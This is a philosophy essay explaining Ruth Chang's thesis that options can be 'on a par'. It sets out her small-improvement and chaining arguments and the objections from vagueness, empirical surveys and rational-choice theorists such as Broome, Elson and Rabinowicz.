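# Ruth Chang's parity, a fourth way for two options to compare

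## Two desserts that are neither better, worse nor equal

The philosopher Ruth Chang calls two options "on a par" when they are comparable but neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Parity is an idea in value theory, the branch of philosophy that studies what it is for one thing to be better than another, but it also affects the theory of rational choice. Standard decision theory allows a person three attitudes to a pair of options: preferring the first, preferring the second, or being indifferent between them. If options can be on a par, the theory needs at least one more attitude.

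Chang uses parity to explain why some choices are hard. In *Hard Choices* (2017) she defines a hard choice as one in which each option is better than the other in some relevant respects and neither seems at least as good as the other overall. The usual examples are choices between careers, places to live and people to marry. She holds that the options in a typical hard choice are on a par. She rejects the explanations that we know too little, that the values at stake have no common measure, and that the options are incomparable.

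Chang holds that a comparison is incomplete until we say what matters in it. Apple pie may be tastier than sorbet but less healthy. She calls what matters the covering consideration, or V. V can be a single quality, such as tastiness, or something as broad as goodness as a career, which may be just a list of relevant points (salary, interest, time for family life). A given V does not apply to everything. The number four has no taste, so the question of whether it is tastier than a fried egg does not arise, and Chang sets such pairs aside.

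Most philosophers have assumed that if two items are comparable in some respect, then one is better or they are equally good. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls this assumption the trichotomy thesis and argues that there is good reason to doubt it. She claims that two items can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equally good. She offered this argument as half of a case, meant to unsettle an assumption that few people had examined.

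The claim depends on distinguishing incommensurability from incomparability. In Chang's usage, two values are incommensurable if no common unit measures them both. It is hard to believe, for example, that pie with cream is 1.43 units more pleasurable than pie without. But the pie with cream may still be plainly tastier, so incommensurable options can be ranked, and choosing between them can be easy. Incomparability is a stronger condition. Two items are incomparable with respect to V when no positive value relation holds between them. A positive relation states how the items stand to each other ("better than"), not merely how they fail to stand ("not worse than"). Usage varies, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, for instance, applies "incommensurable" only to pairs in which neither item is better and the two are not equally good.

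Chang argues that parity cannot be dismissed by defining "comparable" to mean that one of the three relations holds. She imagines a person who recognises only "better" and "worse" and calls every other pair incomparable. This person has overlooked equality, not just used a word oddly, and someone who recognises only three relations might be making the same kind of mistake. The argument shows that the dispute is about more than the meaning of a word, but it does not yet give a reason to side with Chang.

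### The small-improvement argument

Suppose that a diner can have lemon sorbet or apple pie, and that all that matters is which tastes better to the diner right now. The sorbet is tart and cold, the pie sweet and warm. After trying both, the diner judges that neither tastes better. Are they equally tasty, then? Chang's test is to put whipped cream on the pie. The pie now tastes better than it did. (If the improvement is too slight to be sure of, add a second dollop and some cinnamon.) The diner tastes again and finds that even the pie with cream is no tastier than the sorbet. In steps, with tastiness to the diner as the covering consideration throughout:

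1. The pie is neither tastier nor less tasty than the sorbet.
2. The pie with cream is tastier than the pie.
3. The pie with cream is not tastier than the sorbet.
4. Therefore the pie and the sorbet are not equally tasty.
5. Therefore the pie is not better than the sorbet, not worse, and not equally good.

Step 4 relies on a principle that Chang calls the Substitutability of Equality. If two items are equally good with respect to V, either can replace the other in any comparison with respect to V. So if the pie and the sorbet were equally tasty, we could replace "pie" with "sorbet" at the end of step 2 and conclude that the pie with cream is tastier than the sorbet. This contradicts step 3, so the pie and the sorbet are not equally tasty.

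Chang credits the first version of the argument to Ronald de Sousa (1974), who framed it in terms of preference. Joseph Raz (1986) applied it to judgements of value, using a choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the version about preference further back, to a hint in Leonard Savage (1954) and a discussion by Duncan Luce (1958), who attributed it to Howard Raiffa. Chang added the requirement that V be fixed. Earlier versions tended to improve an option by adding an arbitrary good, such as a dollar, that may have had nothing to do with the original comparison. Cream, by contrast, improves the pie in the same respect in which the diner is comparing it with the sorbet.

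### Whether the diner just does not know

Chang reports that Donald Regan, objecting to Raz, questioned whether we should trust the judgements in steps 1 and 3. The argument is most persuasive for items that are good in very different ways, but people also find those items the hardest to compare. Perhaps the pie is slightly better or slightly worse than the sorbet, and the diner can rationally say only "I don't know".

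Chang picked desserts with this objection in mind. People have first-person authority over how things taste to them, so if the diner is functioning normally, the diner's judgement settles the matter, within a margin of error. In 2002 she made the same point with a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea. A sceptic about such a case has to hold that a person who knows everything relevant about two drinks still cannot find out which one tastes better to them. Jeff McMahan suggested a more modest doubt to Chang, that the memory of the coffee fades by the time one gets to the tea. She replied that people could instead compare two dresses hanging side by side and ask themselves which they like better.

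The margin of error is harder to deal with. Adding more cream to the pie solves the problem only if diners still don't judge the pie better than the sorbet once it has improved by well more than the margin. That seems plausible for tastes this different, but it depends on the diners, and the argument doesn't guarantee it.

People's authority over their own sensations also covers some important choices, such as the choice between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year. It does not cover which of two careers is better. For those cases, *Hard Choices* relies on practical certainty, which is enough confidence to act on, given the stakes. Someone on the way to work may be confident enough that the kitchen lights are off to make turning back irrational, but the same confidence would be far too little if the worry were about an infant left in a hot car. Chang argues that people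 can reach practical certainty that neither of two options is better and that they are not equally good. Her 2002 example is an appointments committee that has read everything by two philosophers, Aye and Bea, discussed it thoroughly and consulted widely, and concludes that neither has shown more talent. She says that the committee has positive evidence for its conclusion, and that anyone who thinks it is mistaken must explain why careful people keep making the same mistake.

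This second reply seems to me the weaker one in principle, because being certain enough to act on a claim does not make it true. But Chang needs only one sound case to refute the view that the three relations cover everything, and the desserts may be that case.

### Whether people make these judgements

People are supposed to make the judgements in steps 1 to 3 themselves, so we can test this by asking them. Messerli and Reuter (2016), in *Hard cases of comparison*, asked paid online participants three questions in a row. Of 99 people who compared a successful career as a lawyer with one as an artist, 42 answered that neither was better. When the law career came with two extra holidays, 33 of those 42 still answered "neither". Of those 33, 20 then judged the law career with the extra holidays better than the same career without them, so about a fifth of the sample made all three judgements.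 A separate group of 97 compared jobs at two similar law firms, and roughly 92 of them at first ranked neither firm higher. When one firm offered the extra holidays, 78 of these people switched to it and 9 stayed with "neither".

The groups differed as one would expect if the law firms were equally good and the two careers were not. The evidence for the last step is weaker, since 20 out of 33 is not significantly above chance. A second study compared going out with friends to doing sports, with a dollar as the improvement. About 71% of those who had twice answered "neither" completed the pattern, a significant result. These findings do not show that the judgements are true, and a defender of the ignorance objection can accept all of them.

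Messerli and Reuter describe the pattern as a failure of transitivity, which makes it sound like a lapse in reasoning. These participants violate the principle that if the improved option is better than the original, and the rival is not better than the original, then the improved option is better than the rival. Anyone who accepts the trichotomy thesis has to accept this principle, but someone who rejects the thesis can reject the principle too and still believe that "better than" is transitive.

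In a third experiment, Messerli and Reuter tested whether people were comparing the options at all. They asked 71 people who had ranked neither law nor architecture higher how many extra holidays would make them favour one of the two. The average was about nine, and the answers had no detectable correlation with how much people valued holidays (−0.07). Messerli and Reuter take this as evidence against strict incomparability. They argue that if the options were strictly incomparable, people who cared more about holidays would have needed fewer. The support is weak because it rests on a null result in one small sample.

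The experiment closest to the dessert case gave a less favorable result. Reuter and Messerli (2017), in *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice*, asked participants to name two drinks when they couldn't tell which was better, and then offered a 5% discount on one. Among the 21 who still ranked neither drink higher, only 6 judged the discounted drink better than the same drink at full price. For courses of study, the figure was 17 of 29. But a discount doesn't improve how a drink tastes, so these answers don't count against step 2 of the dessert argument. The order of the questions probably also mattered. When other participants answered only the last question, about 85% of those in the drinks case called the discounted drink better.

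### Whether comparative words leave a gap

In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) argue against the conclusion on linguistic grounds. They hold that for every comparative expression, from "tastier" to "more just", if two things can each be ranked for the quality at all, then one has at least as much of it as the other. This leaves only "more", "less" and "equally". They count Chang as an opponent because items on a par violate this principle, even though she calls them comparable.

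Dorr and colleagues draw part of their evidence from an inference that speakers make without hesitation, from "the pie is not as tasty as the sorbet" to "the sorbet is tastier than the pie". If the two are on a par, the premise is true and the conclusion false, yet the inference sounds faultless, and it does so with other adjectives too. One could object that speakers generalise carelessly from ordinary cases in which it works. Dorr and colleagues respond that many generalisations hold in most cases without sounding logically valid. Most food is not pecan pie, for example, but nobody hears "this is food, so it is not pecan pie" as valid.

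Their other main argument, about chains, carries over from careers to desserts. It involves a long row of pies, each very slightly better than the last, in which the first pie is not tasty and the last one is. Suppose that for any two neighbours in the row, some sorbet is on a par with both. Suppose also that a tasty dessert is tastier than a dessert that is not tasty, which seems obvious. Somewhere in the row, a pie that is not tasty stands next to one that is. If the sorbet for that pair is tasty, it is tastier than the pie that is not. If the sorbet is not tasty, the tasty pie is tastier than it. Either way, the sorbet is not on a par with both pies, which contradicts the first supposition. A defender of parity must therefore reject the principle about tastiness or say that no sorbet is on a par with both neighbours precisely where the pies become tasty. Dorr and colleagues find both options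 hard to believe.

They suggest two explanations for the diner's judgments. "Tastier" is a vague word, so "neither is tastier" may mean only that neither is definitely tastier. Or the standard may shift partway through the argument. Comparing pie with sorbet invites a coarse standard, on which small differences do not count, while comparing pie with creamed pie invites a fine one, and the three premises are not all true on any single standard. First-person authority does not rule out either explanation, because a diner can know everything about both tastes and still be using a vague or shifting word. The survey results do not rule them out either, since the participants answered the questions one after another and could have changed standards between questions.

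One drawback of the view is that it implies there is always a fact about exactly how much tartness offsets how much sweetness, even if it is vague what that fact is. Dorr and colleagues accept this and compare it to the claim that a single cent can separate a good career from one that is not good. Chang argues separately that vagueness cannot account for cases like the two desserts, and her case for parity depends heavily on that argument.

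### A difference with size and no direction

"Neither better, worse nor equal" only rules out three relations between the desserts. Chang's positive account of how they compare starts from the idea of a difference in value, which can have a direction (she calls it "bias") and a size. The difference in tastiness between a bowl of lemon sorbet and a saucer of mud favours the sorbet and is large. The difference between the sorbet and itself has no direction, and its size is zero. Chang claims that the difference between the sorbet and the pie favours neither but is not zero, since the two are delicious in quite different ways.

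| Relation with respect to V | Direction of the difference | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| A is better than B | Towards A | Not zero |
| A is worse than B | Towards B | Not zero |
| A and B are equally good | None | Zero |
| A and B are on a par | None | Not zero |

The last row is impossible for numbers, because if two lengths differ, one is greater. Chang replies that values have qualities as well as quantities, and that nobody has shown that they must behave like lengths. She also holds that two items are on a par if they are very different in quality but "in the same neighborhood" of V overall. A generous slice of pie is in the same neighborhood as a decent bowl of sorbet, but it is simply better than a thimbleful.

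Chang compares a neighbourhood to a grade. Two essays may both earn a B, one original but poorly developed, the other solid but derivative, and they may be on a par. She concedes that one might still be better, but says that the neighbourhood has then been drawn too roughly. This makes the condition hard to use as a test, because the way to find out whether a neighbourhood is narrow enough seems to be to check that neither item in it is better. The condition is more a description of how parity could arise. Not everyone who accepts parity thinks it requires a new basic relation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Erik Carlson has defined it in terms of the three familiar relations.

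If the desserts are on a par, their relation differs logically from both betterness and equality. Parity is symmetric, so if the pie is on a par with the sorbet, the sorbet is on a par with the pie, whereas "tastier than" holds in only one direction. It is irreflexive, meaning that nothing is on a par with itself. The difference between the pie and itself is zero, so the pie is equal to itself. Parity is also nontransitive. The pie with cream is on a par with the sorbet, and the sorbet is on a par with the plain pie, but the pie with cream is better than the plain pie. The Substitutability of Equality, which lets one swap equal items, therefore does not extend to items that are on a par.

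"Not worse than" also stops being transitive. The plain pie is not worse than the sorbet, and the sorbet is not worse than the pie with cream, yet the plain pie is worse than the pie with cream. It also no longer follows that an option is better overall if it is better in one respect and not worse in any other. For example, a legal career that pays more than a philosophical one, and is on a par with it in every other respect, need not be the better career.

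This account of parity assumes that the desserts are comparable. De Sousa and Raz accepted the same kind of premises but concluded that the options are incomparable. On that view, there would be no difference in tastiness between the pie and the sorbet to measure, not even a difference of zero. If the premises of the small-improvement argument hold, it rules out better, worse and equally good, but it cannot decide between parity and incomparability, so it does not by itself establish a fourth relation.

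## Mozart and Michelangelo, and whether they can be compared at all

Suppose that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and that they are not equally creative. Chang needs a second argument, which she calls the chaining argument, to show that they are on a par rather than incomparable. It involves an imaginary, very bad sculptor named Talentlessi.

### From Michelangelo down to Talentlessi

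Mozart is plainly more creative than Talentlessi, a bad sculptor, so a difference of medium does not by itself make two artists incomparable. Chang imagines a long row of sculptors from Michelangelo down to Talentlessi, each just like the one before except slightly worse in one respect that matters to creativity. She calls the difference between neighbours a small unidimensional difference. It need not make a sculptor less creative overall, since too much of one good quality can spoil the whole. The argument depends only on whether such a difference can turn a sculptor who is comparable with Mozart into one who is not.

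Chang thinks that it cannot. According to her Small Unidimensional Difference Principle, if two items are comparable but very different in what makes them good, a small change to one of them in a single respect cannot make them incomparable. With creativity as the covering consideration, the argument runs:

1. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, because Mozart is more creative.
2. A row of small unidimensional differences leads from Talentlessi to Michelangelo.
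3. No step along the row can turn a sculptor who is comparable with Mozart into one who is not.
4. Therefore Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo.
5. Neither of them is more creative, and they are not equally creative.
6. Therefore a fourth relation holds between them.

Chang's argument avoids the controversial assumption that comparability is transitive. A shorter argument would need that assumption to get from the premise that Talentlessi is comparable with both Mozart and Michelangelo to the conclusion that they are comparable with each other.

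Step 2 can fail for some pairs, because enough change in one respect may introduce a new one. Chang's example is a lawyer whose salary rises bit by bit from $82,000 to $515,600, which she gives as the average income of the richest 1% of American households. At some point the lawyer joins the upper class. If that matters to how good the career is, the careers in the row no longer differ in salary alone. Chang suggests either giving the earlier careers a small share of the new value or building two rows, improving one option and worsening the other until the comparison is clear. She needs only one pair for which the row exists, and she sees no such problem with the sculptors.

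### When the respects cannot be traded off

Chang herself gives an exception to the principle in step 3. Many economists from the 1930s onwards held that one person's well-being cannot be weighed against another's. They could still rank some outcomes by a Pareto rule, under which one outcome is better than another if at least one person is better off in it and nobody is worse off. If each outcome is better for somebody, the two outcomes are incomparable.

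In the outcome (10, 9), your well-being is 10 and mine is 9. Under the rule, (10, 10) is better than (10, 9). But if your well-being in the better outcome falls from 10 to 9, the result, (9, 10), is incomparable with (10, 9). A change in one respect has ended comparability, and even a drop to 9.99 would have done so. Chang therefore restricts her principle to comparisons in which the relevant respects can offset one another, and says we have to examine hard cases one by one to see whether it applies.

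Music and sculpture are not exactly like two people's well-being. A Pareto rule for them would make even Mozart and Talentlessi incomparable, because Talentlessi sculpts a little and Mozart, presumably, not at all. So the two arts must trade off, though perhaps only within limits. Suppose that a point for sculpture is worth between half a point and two points for music, and that nothing fixes the rate more precisely. If Mozart has ten points for music, a sculptor with fewer than five points is worse at every rate, and one with more than twenty is better at every rate. In between, the answer depends on the rate, and someone who believes in incomparability can say that the two artists can't be compared. A small difference in one respect, from just below five points for sculpture to just above, would then be enough to end comparability. Chang's restriction does not obviously exclude this, because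 the two arts do offset each other, though only roughly.

### The paradox of the heap

Someone with £1 is not rich, and one more pound cannot make a person rich who wasn't already. If we repeat this step 999,999 times, we conclude that someone with a million pounds is not rich. Philosophers call such an argument a sorites, or a paradox of the heap, after the version about grains of sand. It seems to work only because "rich" is vague, meaning that there are borderline cases to which the word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply.

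The chaining argument has the same form as the sorites paradox, but Chang points out that sound arguments can have this form too. For example, zero is a natural number, and adding one to a natural number always gives another, so we will still have a natural number however many times we add one. She also suggests that "comparable" may not be vague, since things do not seem to be more or less comparable, but she is not sure that this settles the matter. Her main defence is that hard cases like Mozart and Michelangelo are not borderline cases of "better", "worse" or "equally good".

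Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, replies that this defence overlooks the more common kind of vagueness. One can hold that Michelangelo is definitely incomparable with Mozart, that Talentlessi is definitely worse than Mozart, and that there is no exact point between the two sculptors at which comparability with Mozart ends. Michelangelo is then not a borderline case, but some of the sculptors between him and Talentlessi are. The word "heap" is vague in the same way, since a large pile of sand is clearly a heap, but there is no exact number of grains at which a pile becomes one.

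This view would also account for the appeal of Chang's principle. It is hard to believe that one small step could end comparability, just as it is hard to believe that one pound could make someone rich. If "comparable" had a vague edge, the principle would seem true whether or not it was. Insisting that comparability, if it ends at all, must end at an exact point does not help the argument. The principle implies that there is no such point, so anyone who accepts it has already rejected this form of incomparability and does not need the row of sculptors. Elson does not claim to have shown that parity is false, or even that the chaining argument is a sorites, because the two cases differ. We know that something has gone wrong when a millionaire turns out not to be rich, but whether Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable is the point in dispute.

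In a note to a later chapter, *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, Chang answers that "comparable" could be vague only if at least one of the relations that make things comparable were vague. That seems right, but it is consistent with the view Elson describes, on which "less creative than Mozart" has borderline cases somewhere down the row but is definitely false of Michelangelo. Elson's objection therefore stands, and the chaining argument loses most of its force against people who already think the two artists are incomparable.

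Andersson (2016), in *Parity and Comparability*, objects that the principle begs the question and leaves very little room for incomparability. Any difference may be made up of small unidimensional ones. If so, a principle without exceptions would make each item comparable with everything that can be reached from it by small steps. Chang replies that she restricted the principle to certain cases and that incomparable items differ by small steps too. She thinks it holds for Mozart and Michelangelo, and urges readers to consider such cases for themselves. Her reply answers the charge that she has ruled out incomparability everywhere, but it gives no new reason to accept the principle for these two artists.

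### What a coin can settle

Vagueness could also undermine the small-improvement argument, since it may be indeterminate which of the three familiar relations holds, as Dorr and colleagues suggested for the desserts. Chang agrees with the philosopher Justin Klocksiem that the argument alone does not rule out this possibility, and she offers two further arguments against it.

One difference is in how the cases strike us. If Herbert is a borderline case of baldness, we are about as willing to call him bald as not bald. The appointments committee that compared Aye and Bea, however, is inclined to judge that Aye is not more talented than Bea, and has no matching inclination to judge that she is. Ryan Wasserman has suggested that this difference may arise because "bald" applies to one person at a time and "more talented" applies to pairs, but Chang sees no such effect.

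Her other argument, which she considers stronger, is about how to resolve such cases. Jack has to sort things into two piles according to whether a word applies to them. He knows everything relevant, and nothing of practical importance depends on the result. When he comes to Herbert, he may as well flip a coin, and if Jill puts Herbert in the other pile, they do not really disagree. Next, Jack has to decide whether Mozart is more creative than Michelangelo. Chang argues that flipping a coin cannot settle this. If Jill decides differently, she and Jack really disagree, and each can give reasons. Chang calls what is left open after an arbitrary decision "resolutional remainder".

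One could object that Jack and Jill are only choosing different weightings of the factors in creativity, as they might choose different exact meanings for "bald". Chang replies that people also argue about which weighting is right. She accepts that we can settle some questions about creativity by stipulation, such as whether fame during an artist's lifetime counts towards it.

In *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, Elson asks what Jack and Jill could be disagreeing about when they argue over whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo. They know all the facts, so if neither artist is more creative, they both know it, and neither can think that creativity itself is a reason to put Mozart in the "more creative" pile. Elson also compares two versions of a choice between applicants for the last place at a university. One applicant has test scores about 5% higher, and the other has done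 somewhat more volunteering. In the first version, the selectors must admit the better candidate. In the second, they must admit the applicant with the higher scores unless that applicant has done "substantially" fewer hours of volunteering, and it is vague whether the difference is substantial. An arbitrary choice seems equally acceptable in both versions, although only the first requires a value judgement.

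In her later chapter, Chang distinguishes resolutional remainder from unease about high stakes. A teacher who arbitrarily declares one child's finger painting more beautiful than another's has not settled which is more beautiful, even if nobody cares. On Chang's account, the stipulation is false because the paintings are on a par. This gives her a partial reply to Elson, because whoever puts Mozart in the "more creative" pile has made a mistake. But calling Mozart more creative would be just as false if he and Michelangelo were definitely incomparable. Resolutional remainder may therefore count against vagueness, but it gives no reason to prefer parity to incomparability. It also doesn't answer Elson's earlier suggestion that Michelangelo is not a borderline case.

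### Broome's collapsing principle

The philosopher John Broome holds that hard cases are nothing more than vagueness. In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, he compares a reddish orange with a range of colours from pure red to bluish purple. Colours at the red end are definitely redder than the orange, and those at the purple end are definitely less red. Those in the middle might all be borderline cases of "redder" or "less red", or there might be a zone of colours that are definitely neither redder than the orange, nor less red, nor equally red. Broome doubts that such zones exist and argues that there are none for "better than". Since both parity and incomparability would require one, his view excludes both.

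His original argument, from 1997, rests on what he calls the collapsing principle. For any quality F that comes in degrees and any things x and y:

> If it is false that y is more F than x, but not false that x is more F than y, then x is more F than y.

The idea is that x already has the better standing of the two, which should be enough to make it more F. Elson illustrates the argument with a philosophy job and a series of banking jobs that differ only in salary. In the example, the philosophy job is neither better than, worse than, nor equal to any banking job that pays from 100 to 150 thousand. This range has a vague edge, so it is indeterminate whether the banking job that pays 151 thousand is better than the philosophy job.

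The philosophy job is not better than the banking job at 150, so it is not better than the banking job at 151 either. It is indeterminate whether the banking job at 151 is better than the philosophy job, so the claim that it is better is not false. By the collapsing principle, the banking job at 151 is then definitely better, which contradicts the supposition that this is indeterminate. A zone of this kind therefore cannot have a vague edge. Broome finds a perfectly sharp edge incredible, so he concludes that there is no zone. The same reasoning would rule out the vague-edged incomparability that Elson uses against Chang.

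Chang objects that we cannot always line careers up like this, since a small change may introduce a new value or upset the balance of the whole. Her objection limits the scope of Broome's argument, but her own example is still open to it, because she needs a row of small steps from Michelangelo to Talentlessi. If each step makes the sculptor slightly less creative overall, Broome can apply his argument to that row.

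The principle itself is easier to attack. Gustafsson (2018), in *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?*, restates a counterexample from a 2013 article. Two men who want to be cavaliers are alike in every relevant respect, except that one is clearly not bald and the other is a borderline case. Baldness counts against being a good cavalier. The borderline man is certainly not the better cavalier. Whether he is worse depends on whether he is bald, which is indeterminate, so it should also be indeterminate whether the other man is better. But the collapsing principle implies that the other man is definitely better.

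Erik Carlson had earlier used a similar example, in which only one of two alarm clocks is waterproof and it is unclear whether that makes it a better alarm clock. Broome answered that it cannot be indeterminate whether a feature contributes to a thing's value. That answer does not work for the cavaliers, because baldness clearly counts against them and the only doubt is whether one of them is bald.

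An example of Elson's has since persuaded Broome that the collapsing principle has exceptions. For holidays, Elson prefers any large country to any country that is not large, and size makes no further difference. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is a borderline case. The collapsing principle implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, which requires France to be definitely large. It also implies that France is definitely worse than China, which requires France to be definitely not large. Gustafsson denies that this is a strict contradiction, since one could rank borderline large countries between the other two groups, but he still finds the principle implausible. Broome calls Elson's preference highly contrived and thinks the principle may hold in ordinary cases. He now treats the principle as inconclusive evidence.

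*A More Plausible Collapsing Principle* (Andersson and Herlitz 2018) adjusts the principle to avoid the usual counterexamples. In the weaker version that Broome discusses, x need only be definitely either more F than y or equally F. The cavaliers meet this condition, and the weaker principle would still exclude parity. But Broome sees no independent reason to believe it, and a defender of parity has a reason to reject it, because it rules out parity without argument when it is unclear whether the banking job is better than the philosophy job or on a par with it. So the collapsing principle no longer seriously threatens parity, though hard cases may still be vague. *How It All Relates* (Andersson 2017) rejects Broome's argument but still concludes that one of the three familiar relations holds in every hard case, though which one may be unknown or indeterminate.

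### Two choices that lead to a worse outcome

Broome now relies more on a puzzle about choice, based on a story by Jean-Paul Sartre. A student in occupied France can stay with his mother or leave to join the Free French Forces in Britain. On Monday he could leave by a fairly safe route, but he chooses to stay. By Tuesday only a more dangerous route is open, and he takes it. He ends up with something definitely worse than he could have had on Monday. Yet if staying is definitely neither better nor worse than leaving by either route, he seems to have done nothing wrong on either day.

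Broome thinks that the chooser must have gone wrong somewhere, and vagueness explains how. Under each permissible way of making "better" precise, either the safe route is better than staying, so Monday's choice was wrong, or staying is better than the dangerous route, so Tuesday's was. It is therefore definite that one of the choices was wrong, although it may be indeterminate which.

Chang uses a similar case to argue the opposite. Someone turns down a banking career for interior design, and then gives up design for the same banking career without its year-end bonus. Chang calls this "normative leakage" and thinks it can be perfectly rational, because hard choices are where people can change the direction of their lives, even if they lose something by it. Vagueness would make leakage a mistake, and she takes this as a reason to reject the vagueness view. Elson notes that in 2005 she held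 that choosing one option could make it irrational to switch later to a worse version of the other. In the later chapter, an earlier choice has this effect when it involved a commitment. The example seems weak evidence for either side, since Broome and Chang disagree about the verdict a theory should explain. Broome finds it intuitively permissible for the student to change his mind on Tuesday, and may place most of the fault in Monday's choice.

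### Vagueness without the principle

Elson defends the vagueness view without using the collapsing principle. Katie, who lives in Sweden, is choosing between a cheap beach holiday in Florida and an expensive trip to see polar bears in Churchill, Manitoba. Suppose a holiday's value is its adventure score plus its price score multiplied by an exchange rate. Florida scores 8 for price and 3 for adventure, and Churchill scores 2 for price and 6.3 for adventure. At a rate of 0.5, Churchill wins by 7.3 to 7, and at 0.6, Florida wins by 7.8 to 7.5. If it is vague which rate is right for Katie, it is vague which holiday is better, and it remains vague if Churchill becomes five kronor more expensive.

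The model explains why hard cases typically arise when each option is better in some respect, since that is when the exchange rate matters. Even then, the comparison is not hard if one option is better at every admissible rate. The model also explains why two very different options are rarely exactly equal, because all the scores and the rate would have to balance precisely.

Elson also argues that words for value are vague anyway. Suppose that whether someone who gives £5 a month to charity is stingy depends on whether they are rich. A merchant who gives that amount and is a borderline case of being rich must then also be a borderline case of being stingy. Since we already need vagueness, and it seems to produce everything we observe in hard cases, Elson asks why we should add a fourth relation. This argument puts the burden of proof on Chang, but it does not show that parity is impossible,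 and Elson admits to having no convincing account of sequences like the student's two choices.

Chang replies that the right exchange rate is often a substantive question. People who weigh the parts of justice differently have rival conceptions of justice, not just different ways to make the word precise. This is a good reason not to treat every disagreement about weights as vagueness. But it doesn't follow that the options are on a par, since there could be a correct weighting that nobody has found, or the options could be incomparable.

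## A career in law or philosophy, and whether a machine could choose it

Someone who has to choose between two careers may not care whether philosophers call them on a par, incomparable or vaguely ranked. Chang thinks it makes a practical difference. In *Hard Choices*, a person can become a lawyer and have financial security, or become a philosopher and have a life of intellectual excitement. Chang holds that the two are on a par as careers for that person. She gives each relation its own response:

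| How the two careers compare | Response | Within practical reason? |
|---|---|---|
| One is better | Choose it | Yes |
| They are equally good | Pick either, for instance by flipping a coin | Yes |
| They are incomparable | Plump for either | No |
| They are on a par | Commit to one, or drift into one | Yes |

Picking and plumping are both arbitrary, since no reason guides the person to one option over the other. But a person who picks has concluded that the options are equally good and can sensibly act on that by tossing a coin, while a person who plumps has no conclusion to act on. Chang infers that choosing between incomparable options is not an exercise of practical reason. She argues that since people do choose careers rationally, the careers in a typical hard choice are not incomparable.

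Raz thinks that such careers are incomparable, but that one can still choose rationally between them. Suppose a pear and a banana are incomparable as desserts, and you want the pear. In Raz's view, wanting it does not count in the comparison, but it can still make choosing the pear rational. Chang replies that if the want matters, it should have gone into the comparison, and the pear may then be better. If it doesn't matter, she says, bringing it in afterwards replaces the original choice with a different one.

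### How committing is supposed to create a reason

Chang distinguishes reasons by their source. A given reason comes from something other than the will, such as a fact about what is valuable or what would satisfy a desire. A person creates a will-based reason by putting their will behind something. The fact that philosophy is exciting is a given reason to become a philosopher, already counted in the comparison with law. If someone choosing between the two commits to intellectual excitement, that fact also becomes a will-based reason, and they may now have most reason to choose philosophy. Someone else with the same options could commit to financial security and have most reason to choose law.

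Will-based reasons can settle the matter only when the given reasons are on a par. Chang includes this limit so that nobody can create a good reason to murder just by willing it. She also distinguishes committing from promising. A promise needs another person to accept it, and it triggers a reason already contained in the general principle that people should keep their promises. A commitment needs no one else's acceptance and doesn't bind you in the future. You can commit to building a life with George, until now a casual fling, and withdraw a moment later.

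Instead of committing, a person can drift into law because it is the safest course or because it will please their parents, without standing behind either feature. Chang says many law students have done this. She says drifting is rational too, because it goes against no given reason.

Chang's argument that commitments create reasons has three steps. First, a commitment is not just a belief, desire or plan, because it involves willing something to be a reason. Second, willing this presupposes that one can succeed, much as stipulating what a word means presupposes that one can give it a meaning. Third, it is implausible that some principle independent of the will gives people reasons because they engage in this kind of activity. So if commitments change our reasons, they do so by being the source of new ones. The argument does not show that commitments do change our reasons. Someone who thinks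 that committing merely strengthens a person's resolve can accept all three steps, because people can presuppose that they will succeed at something and still fail.

Chang's own view also seems open to an objection like the one she raises against Raz, since excitement appears to count once in the comparison and again after the commitment. She can answer that these are two reasons with different sources. But Raz could say something similar about the pear, so the dispute depends on whether the will can do something that wanting cannot.

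### When it is permissible to prefer either

In *Value and Parity*, Joshua Gert (2004) explains the same cases without will-based reasons. For Gert, calling one option better than another means roughly that not choosing the first would be a mistake. Two options are on a par when neither choice would be a mistake, and this can remain true if one option improves slightly. He thought this removed the need for a fourth basic relation.

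In *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, Chang (2005) replies that defining a relation in more basic terms does not get rid of it. If we defined every colour by its wavelength, red would still be a colour in the same sense as blue. She points out that Gert's definition also fits incomparable options, because choosing either of them need not be a mistake.

Wlodek Rabinowicz fills this gap in *Modeling parity and incomparability* by considering every way a person could permissibly rank the options. Law is better than philosophy if every permissible ranking puts it higher, and the two are equally good if every permissible ranking ties them. They are on a par if it is permissible to prefer law and also permissible to prefer philosophy. They are incomparable if it is not permissible to prefer either or to be indifferent between them. So if the careers are on a par, two people who know the same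 facts can prefer different ones without either being mistaken.

Gert had represented the value of an option by a range of numbers instead of a single number. Under his rule, one option is better than another only if its whole range lies above the other's. Suppose that law has the range 4 to 8 and philosophy 3 to 7. The ranges overlap, so neither career is better. But any improved legal career would need a range entirely above 8, which would make it better than philosophy too. The account was meant to allow a slight improvement to law that still leaves it no better than philosophy, and the rule makes this impossible. The rule also fails to make an option equal to itself, because identical ranges overlap.

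Chang proves that, given some modest assumptions, only one rule for comparing ranges allows parity. Under this rule, one option is better than another if neither end of its range is lower and at least one end is higher. Two options are on a par if one range lies strictly inside the other, as 3 to 7 lies inside 2 to 8.

She also argues against this rule, using three fruit juices that are on a par in taste. If apple has the range 1 to 9, orange 2 to 8 and pineapple 3 to 7, any drink better than both apple and pineapple must have a range with a top of at least 9 and a bottom of at least 3, which also makes it better than orange. Yet it seems possible that a mixture of any two juices tastes better than either alone but not better than the third. Chang concludes that ranges cannot represent parity.

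Rabinowicz also rejects ranges, and his permissible rankings can accommodate Chang's juice example. If every permissible ranking puts each mixture above its own two ingredients, but rankings may differ on whether it beats the remaining juice, then all the judgements in the example are consistent. This makes his account a serious rival to hers as a description of parity. It also makes the career choice less mysterious, because someone who prefers philosophy can act on that preference without creating a new reason. It is less helpful to someone who has thought about both careers and still prefers neither.

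### Boot's objection that parity gives no guidance

Boot (2008), in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*, argues that parity is no different from incomparability for the person choosing. In both cases, the person can rationally choose either option, and it matters which one they take. Boot compares Chang's proposal to renaming an untreatable disease, which does not make the disease curable.

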